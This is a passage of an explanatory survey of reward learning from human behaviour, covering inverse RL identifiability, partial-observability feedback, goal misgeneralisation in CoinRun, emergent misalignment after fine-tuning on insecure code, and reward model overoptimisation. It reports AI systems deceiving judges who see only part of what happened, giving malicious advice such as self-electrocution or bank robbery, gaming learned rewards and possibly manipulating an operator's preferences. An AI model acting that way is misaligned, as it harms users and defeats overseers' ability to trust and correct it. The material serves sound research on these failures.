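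Most IRL methods assume that mistakes are random and that worse ones are rarer. Christiano objects that human decisions come from many interacting processes, not from a rational agent with some noise added. He doubts that describing how people depart from rationality is any easier than describing human behaviour completely. He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is good enough. Such a model probably isn't good enough for designing a city or running a company.

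### Simple explanations can be the wrong ones

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a formal version of this worry. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The learner sees the complete policy, π = p(R), and has to work out p and R.

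Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π is consistent with all of them. Machine learning usually handles this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The table applies their construction to the owner who crosses the rug only when the phone rings.

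| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | Ignore the reward and act as the owner does | 0 for everything |
| Genuine | Plan well, but take the shortest route when the phone rings | +10 for delivery, −5 for crossing the rug, −1 for each step |
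| Genuine, reversed | Reverse the sign of every reward, then plan as the genuine planner does | −10 for delivery, +5 for crossing the rug, +1 for each step |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour. Watching the owner in more rooms can reduce the ambiguity that remains when the behavioural model is correct, but it can't show which of the five is right.

A program for any of these explanations can also produce the owner's policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The fully rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations add very little to that program, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The genuine explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects the owner in each situation. A preference for short programs therefore favours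 the three implausible explanations. It also gives almost no reason to choose the genuine explanation over its reverse, in which the owner wants the exact opposite, because reversing it adds little more than two minus signs.

The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the genuine explanation is longer but do not prove it. They point out that views of what is rational differ between cultures, and that the order of questions can change how someone assesses their own values. An explanation that fits human judgement must therefore contain information that is not in the behaviour.

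### Would modest assumptions about people be enough?

People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from watching behaviour, and hope that a learner with a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

If we assume that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, we can rule out the anti-rational, indifferent and reversed explanations. The fully rational explanation, that the owner wants to cross the rug whenever the phone rings, is still possible. We could exclude it too by assuming that only deliveries, crossings and steps matter, but then we would have to treat every crossing as a mistake, even if the owner was hurrying to take an important call. Modest assumptions can rule out the absurd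 explanations, but choosing between the plausible ones takes more specific knowledge of the person.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that irrational behaviour sometimes makes a reward easier to infer, if the algorithm correctly models the kind of irrationality involved. Assuming that everyone is Boltzmann-rational harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead chooses a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

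Researchers can build known biases into the model by hand or try to learn them from data. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report that researchers who tried in 2019 to learn biases from demonstrations of similar tasks concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

### Measuring the error in a reward function

Even a good behavioural model will be slightly wrong, so we need to know whether a small error in the model produces a small error in the inferred reward. Measuring that error by comparing rewards number by number is misleading. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the behaviour, while two tiny reward functions with opposite signs have almost the same numbers but lead to opposite behaviour.

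*STARC* (2023) introduced distances that avoid this problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, calculate one as follows:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, find the one whose squared rewards have the smallest sum.
2. Divide it by the square root of that sum, unless the sum is zero.
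3. Do the same for the other reward function, then halve the straight-line distance between the two results.

For the cup, we can treat the choice of route as a single decision. The true returns are 3 for crossing, 6 for going round and 0 for staying put. Here the first step subtracts the average, which gives (0, 3, −3), and the second step gives (0, 0.71, −0.71).

| Learned reward function | Returns for crossing, going round and staying put | STARC distance from the true reward |
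|---|---|---|
| Every reward doubled | 6, 12, 0 | 0 |
| g = 10, k = 3 | 5, 6, 0 | 0.18 |
| g = 10, k = 0 | 8, 6, 0 | 0.37 |
| Zero for everything | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| g = 10, k = 500 | −492, 6, 0 | 0.70 |
| Every sign reversed | −3, −6, 0 | 1 |

The STARC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It can be large even when the same route is best under both. For example, with k = 500, the robot goes round the rug, as it should, but it would stay put rather than take a 2% risk of crossing the rug by accident. A small distance limits the loss from optimising the learned reward instead of the true one, while a large distance means the loss could be serious.

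### Which errors can a learner tolerate?

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate. It can tolerate a person's errors exactly when the person behaves as a Boltzmann-rational person would with a slightly different reward function, within the permitted STARC distance of their own.

Skalse and Abate had already proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a wrong β meets this condition. Suppose the owner's β is 0.5 but the robot assumes 1. With unlimited recordings, the robot infers g = 7 and k = 3.5. These values halve all three returns and leave their ranking unchanged. But the robot still counts each step as 1, so it can choose wrongly in another room. If the detour there took six steps, the robot would cross the rug, although the owner would go round it.

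Errors about the discount factor or about where actions lead never meet the condition. However small the error, the learner can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, a distance it could guarantee by ignoring the data and always returning a reward of zero.

To see why, imagine two owners who both think that a dry floor is slippery. They expect a step to the right to take them straight to the right or along either diagonal, with equal probability. One owner values each result at 1. The other values the straight move at −1 and each diagonal at 2, which also averages 1. If both reverse the signs of these values for steps to the left, they will always behave alike. But every step actually goes straight, so one owner's reward favours going right and the other's favours going left. The distance between these rewards is 1, so any reward the robot infers must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

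A wrong discount factor causes similar problems because potential shaping cancels out only when the discount factor is correct. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

Small errors in the recorded behaviour can be just as harmful. An owner who hardly cares which route they take will choose almost at random, so a slight change in the recorded frequencies can reverse the sign of the inferred reward. Requiring the reward function to be large doesn't help, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour.

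These results describe worst cases, and a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to invalidate a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that designers might exclude such pairs by restricting the reward functions that the learner can consider, but the designers would have to be sure that the true one was still included.

### Evidence that better models give better rewards

Hong and colleagues also found a bad worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward the algorithm gets badly wrong. This person departs from the model at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues proved that

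expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's policy and the model

Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound. The constant c is larger when action probabilities depend more sharply on the reward's parameters. Roughly, the condition is that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate became more rewarding. Many natural biases satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

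Hong and colleagues applied the bound to wrong beliefs about the discount factor and about where actions lead, the same errors that Skalse and Abate found intolerable. The two papers reach different conclusions because their assumptions differ. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which rules out ambiguity from potential shaping, and they measure error by the difference between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions usually fit and that similar parameters can produce opposite rankings. Hong and colleagues' assumptions are more plausible for a reward with a few weights on named features than for a large neural network.

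Their experiments were also simple in that the algorithm had to learn only one number. In the game Lunar Lander, this was the position of the landing pad. They recorded ten players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, and cloned a policy from the recordings. The clone then served as the demonstrator, while they gradually changed the algorithm's model of it from near-perfect play to the clone's actual behaviour. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved. Results were similar for simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or wrong about their control of the game's movements. This is encouraging for simple rewards, but the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's results is much less likely to arise when only one number is unknown.

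### People who teach and people who simply act

People may behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish literal people, who just do the task, from pedagogic people, who choose actions that teach. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

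Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. The probability that the grass is forbidden rises to 2/3 if the robot assumes the person is literal, and to 1 if it assumes the person is pedagogic. If it assumes the person is pedagogic when they are literal, it may avoid the grass unnecessarily.

Milli and Dragan proved that it is safer for a robot to assume that a person is literal than to assume that they are pedagogic, meaning that they are trying to help the robot. They treat teaching as a game in which the person and the robot share a payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's guess. A robot that assumes a literal person does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one. With a literal person, it also does at least as well as a robot that wrongly assumes a pedagogic one. Mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal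 one is therefore never worse than the opposite mistake.

They tested this on data from 60 online workers who had walked through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points of a learner who would see their demonstration. As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed people were pedagogic did worst when they were literal. Even when people were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the robot that assumed they were literal, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that only 70% of those trying to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. A mixture of the two models predicted their behaviour far better, but using it didn't improve the robot's inferences.

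Milli and Dragan also showed that a model can predict people better and still be worse for inferring what they want. In the cup example, suppose we record nine choices. Owners who don't mind the rug being crossed cross it twice and go round once. Owners who do mind go round twice and stay put four times. A model that gives the second group a 1/3 chance of going round matches the data exactly. But the first group has the same chance, so seeing someone go round leaves the robot at even odds. If the model instead gives the second group a 2/3 chance, it predicts their behaviour less well, but the robot now infers a 2/3 probability that someone who goes round minds. This matches the data, in which two of the three choices to go round came from owners who mind. The model's error partly makes up for the robot wrongly assuming that both groups are equally common.

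### Judges who see only part of what happened

The usual model of comparisons assumes that the judge knows what happened in each attempt. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a person whose friend must go into hiding. An AI system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the person's life. If the system reports that the friend is safe either way and the person believes it, they may prefer the case in which it abandoned the friend. The error comes from the person's false belief about what happened, not from their values.

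People have made similar mistakes in experiments. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered in front of it. People watching the video gave it good ratings because they thought it had succeeded. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proved that feedback from judges who see only part of what happened can lead a language model to deceive them or to overjustify its behaviour, which means going to unnecessary lengths to look good.

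Suppose a camera records the robot delivering the cup but doesn't show the rug. A judge who scores each trip gives 8 to the route across the rug and 6 to the route round it, although crossing is really worth 3. A robot that accepts these scores will learn to cross. Lang and Forré propose that the learner should instead apply each score to what the judge believes happened. They describe an attempt by its features, which here are deliveries, rug crossings and steps, and use the same weights w twice:

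true return = w · (the attempt's actual features)

judge's score = w · (the features that the judge believes it has)

The judge believes the hidden crossing had features (1, 0, 2) and the trip round the rug had (1, 0, 4). From the scores of 8 and 6, the robot can work out that delivery is worth 10 and each step costs 1, but it can't learn anything about the rug. If another camera shows the rug during a crossing, the judge believes the features are (1, 1, 2) and gives a score of 3, so the weight on crossings must be −5. The robot can then calculate that the hidden crossing was also worth 3, even though the judge gave it 8.

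Lang and Forré proved when this works in general. Some ambiguity remains if changing the weights would alter an attempt's true return without altering any of the judge's scores. The ambiguity disappears if every possible attempt's features are a weighted sum of the features the judge believes the attempts have. In the example, this condition holds once the second camera shows the rug.

The method requires the learner to know what the judge believes, and a wrong assumption about those beliefs is a new misspecification. A judge who sees everything can still be mistaken, for example about whether a long mathematical proof is correct. Lang and Forré show that the learner's model of the judge doesn't have to be exact if it is flexible enough to represent the judge's real beliefs and values. They suggest building such a model from a foundation model's internal representations, but their theoretical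 paper doesn't test this. In small experiments, *When Your AIs Deceive You* found that accounting for what the judge could see can improve performance.

The learner may also have too little information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a chatbot sees a user's words and clicks but not their beliefs or goals. Two conversations can reach the same message but call for different replies, and a reward model that considers only that message can't distinguish them.

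### Posed and mislabelled photographs

A photograph of the cup in the cupboard looks the same whether the owner planned the trip well or panicked when the phone rang, so the robot can learn from outcome examples without modeling how the owner plans. It still needs a model of how the owner chose the photographs, including how often the owner tried each place, as in the example of the two shelves, and whether the owner posed the scene.

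If the owner puts the cup in the cupboard by hand and leaves the door open so the camera can see the cup, every photograph will show an open door, and the robot may learn to leave the door open. Soares retells an old parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one, so the program learned to judge brightness. It passed its test because the test photographs came from the same two days.

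Mislabelled photographs can do harm out of proportion to their number. Suppose 95 of the owner's photographs show the cup in the cupboard and 5, included by mistake, show it on the counter. Eysenbach and colleagues' recursive classification method in effect compares how common a state is in the photographs with how common it is in the robot's own practice. If the robot has reached the cupboard 19 times as often as the counter, both places look equally successful, because 95/19 = 5/1. If it has reached the counter even less often, the counter looks better. The error shrinks if the robot visits the counter more.

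A designer could assume that a fixed share of the photographs are wrong, as Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer 10% of comparisons at random. This would help with occasional slips, but not if the owner misunderstands the task and makes the same mistake in every photograph.

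## Does the learned objective hold in situations the data did not cover?

Even if all the owner's photographs are correct, they show only a few rooms, and the robot may have to work in others. Soares considered this problem for systems far more capable than a household robot. He starts from the fact that nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in a video, but a program can learn one from labelled examples. Perhaps a system could likewise learn which outcomes are good from outcomes that people have labelled. Soares imagines a system that builds a causal model of the world, predicts the outcome of each available action, and takes the action whose outcome it rates highest. Every new label adjusts the ratings.

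### Several rules can fit the same labels

A set of labels usually fits more than one rule, and the learner may settle on one that nobody intended. Soares calls this an unforeseen induction. The standard illustration is the tank parable from the previous section, which is not a documented experiment. An article on Arbital tells it differently, with the tanks in the sunny photographs, but in both versions the labels fit a rule about brightness as well as they fit a rule about tanks.

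Suppose people label scenes of happy human beings as good and scenes of pointless suffering as bad. These labels also fit a simpler rule, that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are good, and machines that mimic happy people would satisfy it. A single low-rated example of such a machine would show that the simpler rule is wrong, but Soares thinks it entirely plausible that nobody would include one, because the difference is too obvious to people.

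Bill Hibbard proposed something of this kind in 2001 and later acknowledged the flaw. A simple system would learn to recognise positive emotions from faces, voices and body language, and a more intelligent one would then act to produce them. Soares describes the possible results by three quantities: how many human-shaped things appear happy, how large they are, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all human experience, these things are about two metres tall and matter as much as people do. Examples from ordinary life therefore can't show what to do when size or moral worth changes.

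The same problem arises if the cup's owner has a red rug and nothing else in the room is red. Every trip round the rug then fits both "avoid rugs" and "avoid red floors". Suppose the reward has a separate penalty for each. Unlimited recordings of an owner who sometimes makes mistakes would show that the two penalties add up to 5, but not how to divide that total. Light regularization on the squared weights would split it evenly, at 2.5 each.

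The robot moves to a house with a grey rug, where the detour takes six steps. It calculates a return of 10 − 2 − 2.5 = 5.5 for crossing and 4 for going round, so it crosses. By the owner's reward, crossing returns 3, so the robot should have gone round. Every action has the same effect as before, so this failure differs from those under changed dynamics in an earlier section.

Other kinds of evidence have the same gap. A cloned policy may avoid rugs, or it may avoid anything red. If the owner compares two deliveries, the one that crosses the rug also crosses something red, so the robot can't tell which of the two affected the owner's choice. If every photograph shows the cup in a white cupboard, the robot may learn to look for white doors.

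### When a better model has nothing for the labels to refer to

Labels also depend on a description of the world, and the system may later replace that description. In Soares's example, programmers want a system to produce diamond. They think of physics in terms of atoms, so they label each outcome by how many carbon atoms are bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds atoms in the system's model of the world.

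Later, the system develops a nuclear model of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool searches for atoms among the basic objects and finds none, so every outcome in this model appears to contain no diamond and rates 0. But the system still gives a tiny probability to a world in which carbon atoms are basic. If that probability is one in a million, an action that would make 1,000 diamonds in such a world has an expected rating of 0.001, and the system will choose it if every other action rates 0.

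A physicist would say that a nucleus with six protons belongs to a carbon atom. Soares calls getting a system to make this connection "ontology identification", where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. One possible solution is for the system to work out what the labels described, then attach them to the matching parts of each new model. Soares considers this promising but far from usable. It probably requires a better understanding of models with several levels of description, since people usually think about cups and cupboards rather than atoms.

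### Why Soares turned to models of the person

Labeling scenes of happy people as good doesn't establish whether the people's brains matter more than the breeze in the scene. However, a system with a detailed model of people may already have enough information to determine this. Soares therefore considers marking one part of the system's world model as "the operator", extracting that person's preferences from it, and adjusting the ratings to match. IRL is one way to extract the preferences. With this approach, the programmers would no longer need a training set that covers everything people care about.

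However, they need a way to extract preferences from a model of a person, which human error makes difficult. The diamond problem also recurs, because the system may model the operator first as a simple reward function, then as a collection of cells, and later as atoms, and it must find the same preferences in each model.

The system may also be able to change what the operator wants. If it could persuade the cup's owner to stop caring about the rug, the owner would be easier to satisfy, so persuasion might receive a high rating. Soares points out that banning the system from influencing the operator wouldn't solve this, because even asking a question influences the person who answers it.

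Better prediction may not help either. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* argues that human values appear only in descriptions more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. With enough resources, a system that learns only to predict will come under pressure to use lower-level descriptions, where those values are hard to find.

### The agent that ran past the coin

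Soares's examples were thought experiments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a real case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only way to earn points is to reach the coin, which is worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

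Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. The reward function was correct throughout, but reaching the coin and reaching the end always earned the same reward in the training levels. They compare this to partial identifiability in IRL.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but an agent that ignores coins would have touched it by accident in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

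Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the agent was running to the right or heading for the wall. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the critic, which estimates the value of each state and guides the policy's training, gave the highest value to states just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Someone who inspected the learned values would therefore have wrongly predicted what the agent would do at the wall.

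In a maze game, another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, but the training rewards did not distinguish between the two. A third agent was trained to open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were useless.

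More varied training helps. The CoinRun agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's location. Someone also has to notice what the training data holds constant, such as the coin's position or the red color of every rug in the recordings.

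*CoinRun* also tested an agent that keeps learning in the new levels without any reward information. This agent went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. The approach requires some experience of the new situation before anyone relies on the agent.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

The CoinRun agent had to learn what a coin was from the game itself. Large language models have already learned a great deal before they are trained on demonstrations, but they can also learn something unintended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer containing insecure code. In what is called emergent misalignment, the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including telling users to electrocute themselves.

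Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and also caused it by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, while correct advice did not cause it. After training on bad advice about cars, one model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding incorrect answers through reinforcement learning also caused misalignment. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have drawn on something the model already represented.

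To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. On this account, the model learned from its original training text to represent malicious characters, and bad demonstrations make those representations more active.

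*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had behaved well. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

This doesn't explain why a model would become generally malicious when it could learn only to write bad code. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* investigated this by trying to make a model give bad medical advice without becoming generally malicious.

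| Training data and method | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | About 60% | About 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects | Up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty worked, but when the researchers removed it and continued training, the model became generally misaligned. This general solution fitted the medical examples better with a smaller change to the model, and random noise damaged it less.

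One commenter on the post suggested a reason. A narrowly misaligned model needs an internal test for medical questions, and the training loss heavily penalises the occasional failure of that test. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives each demonstrated answer a probability of 0.5, so its loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. A narrow model gives 0.6 in 95% of cases, but only 0.001 in the 5% where its test fails. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.9 = 0.83, which is higher than the general model's even though the narrow model does better in most cases. Another commenter doubted that the test would fail so often, since language models are good at recognising medical questions.

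The conference version, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that surveyed experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. But it may be possible to predict which prompts will produce misaligned answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activations. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predict how aligned its answers will be afterward.

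Li and colleagues think this counts against the persona explanation. When they instead told models to act evil, distance from the data had no consistent relationship with how malicious the answers were. Presenting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own "misalignment direction" reduced the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing one taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

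These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model completely to one evil character, but they are compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens malicious features mainly for prompts that resemble the training data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. They consider the cause unsettled, partly because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that data that pass a safety screen can still make a model misaligned, so checking the demonstrations for harmful content doesn't fully prevent the problem.

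### Do large models already have the right concepts?

If a model already understands what people mean by harm or happiness, demonstrations only have to identify the right concept. In a comment on the Arbital article, Christiano argues that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about an unfamiliar image. The hard part would then be getting the system to act on that prediction.

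Research on emergent misalignment suggests that pretrained models represent malicious behaviour well enough for researchers to strengthen or suppress it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fully suppressed the misalignment by training it on 200 harmless examples. This indirectly weakens the part of Soares's worry that concerns learning human concepts from a few labels. It doesn't show that training will select the intended concept, since training on insecure code selected a much broader one.

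Even the quick recovery may sometimes have a superficial cause. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately, but traced this largely to a difference in answer length. When the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Asking about what the data left open

The robot could resolve the ambiguity about the red rug by asking about a grey rug and a red plastic mat. Soares proposes that a system should look for such gaps in its data and ask its operators about them, but the right questions are hard to find.

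In many existing methods, the user labels cases near the boundary of the learned rule. The Arbital article explains why this can fail. A program that has learned to detect brightness instead of tanks might show the user meaningless images of medium brightness. The user would label them as containing no tanks, and the program would raise its brightness threshold, which only refines the wrong rule.

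The article suggests blocking the rule the program has learned, then retraining the program to see whether it learns another. Alternatively, the program could generate images that fit its rule and check whether a second program can tell them from the real examples. If the rule depends only on brightness, the generated images needn't contain tanks, so the second program should easily spot them.

A system may also find far too many ambiguities. Soares imagines a system that spends one week asking about wind and another asking about elevation, and asks about brains long after the programmers have lost interest. Twenty yes-or-no features that never varied in the data have more than a million combinations. A pretrained model could help by predicting which features people are likely to care about, but it could overlook the same things as the programmers.

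Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator asks for help only when its models of the demonstrator make different predictions. If every model treated grey rugs as ordinary floor, all the models would predict that the demonstrator was willing to cross them, and the imitator wouldn't ask.

### Rejecting unfamiliar cases

The Arbital article also suggests drawing a narrower boundary around the examples, even if that makes the rule more complicated. The robot would treat as safe only floors that closely resembled those its owner had walked on, so it would avoid both the grey rug and the red mat. Likewise, a narrow concept of a happy person could exclude a machine that only looks like one.

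This caution also excludes good cases that are new. The robot might avoid putting the cup in a blue cupboard, and a cautious CoinRun agent might reject every level in which the coin had moved.

The robot also needs a reliable measure of unfamiliarity. The distance that Li and colleagues used worked well for comparing prompts with different meanings, but it hardly predicted the effects of small changes to the same prompt. Adding a few random tokens to a question could change how malicious the answer was by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale. A filter based on distance alone could therefore miss changes in wording that make a model's behaviour much worse.

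### Treating a stated reward as evidence about its original setting

A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular settings in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the function as evidence of what the designer wanted in those settings. If the function omits something that never appeared in them, the omission is not evidence of whether the designer cares about it.

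Their model is another Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the options are the reward functions that the designer could have written:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return from using the stated reward in the original setting)

The robot uses Bayes' theorem to infer how likely each possible true reward is, given the stated one. Suppose the cup's owner writes a reward of 10 for delivery and −1 for each step, with no penalty for rugs. The robot initially treats k = 0 and k = 5 as equally likely, and assumes that the owner chose which of these two values to write, with β = 1.

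If the original room had no rug, the robot would have behaved the same with or without the penalty, so the probability of k = 5 stays at 0.5. If the room had a rug on the direct path and a four-step detour, leaving out the penalty would have sent the robot across the rug most of the time. An owner with k = 5 would have left it out with probability 0.08, and an owner with k = 0 with probability 0.84. The probability of k = 5 therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.84), or about 0.09.

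The robot must also decide how to act when it is uncertain. Suppose the original room had no rug, and the new room has a rug that the robot can avoid by taking a six-step detour.

| How the robot uses the stated reward | Return for crossing | Return for going round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it literally | 8 | 4 | Cross |
| Averages over k = 0 and k = 5 | 5.5 | 4 | Cross |
| Assumes the worst case, k = 5 | 3 | 4 | Go round |

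The robot goes round only if it is averse to risk as well as uncertain about k, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine inverse reward design with risk-averse planning.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the combination in Lavaland, a grid world of grass, dirt, lava and target squares. The designer wrote a reward for a map without lava, which encouraged the robot to reach the target and prefer dirt to grass. On a new map with lava, a robot that took the reward literally drove straight through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design went around it. The second robot also avoided lava in a harder version, where the designer had not built a lava detector and the robot had to reason from raw observations.

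Another map posed a problem similar to that of the red rug. Two sensor readings that had always agreed in the original setting now disagreed about some squares, with one indicating grass and the other a target. The literal robot went to those squares, while the robot using inverse reward design went to a target on which both readings agreed.

An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer might have written. One of the paper's approximations treats the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the original setting as demonstrations, then applies maximum-entropy IRL to them. The same caution could apply to a reward learned from recordings, since they also come from particular rooms.

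The method requires knowing which settings the designer had in mind, and its possible reward functions must include one close to the truth. It can also make the robot too cautious to be useful. If a rug covers the whole floor and k could be as high as 500, crossing has a worst-case return of −492, so the robot stays put. If the owner's k is really 5, the robot has given up a return of 3 that it could have secured by asking a single question.

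## What happens when a capable system optimises the learned objective?

A robot that maximises a learned reward looks for whatever scores highest, so an error that is rare in the data can determine what it does. Suppose the cup's owner has scored thousands of the robot's trips, and the reward model predicts the correct returns for crossing the rug, going round it and staying put. In one recording in a thousand, the robot threw the cup into the cupboard from across the room. The cup broke, so the true return was −10, but the model predicts 7. Its average error over all the recordings is only 0.001 × 17 = 0.017. The robot throws every cup, because the model predicts 7 for throwing and 6 for going round, and each throw leaves the owner 16 points worse off than going round would.

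Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that low average error doesn't guarantee low regret (the true return lost by following the robot's policy instead of the best one). For a given mix of recordings that covers every behaviour, a small enough error does guarantee low regret. In the example, the robot prefers throwing only if the model's errors on throwing and going round add up to at least 16, so an average error below 0.016 would rule throwing out. But if throws made up only one recording in a million, the error would have to be below 0.000016. For any level of accuracy a designer demands, there is some mix of data on which a model can be that accurate and still allow high regret.

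The robot's abilities matter too. A robot that couldn't throw would have gone round the rug with the same reward model.

### How the true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. People's judgements would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted smaller proxy models to these labels, then optimised the proxies by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gold score followed these formulas:

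Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain is gone. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think the system was still improving.

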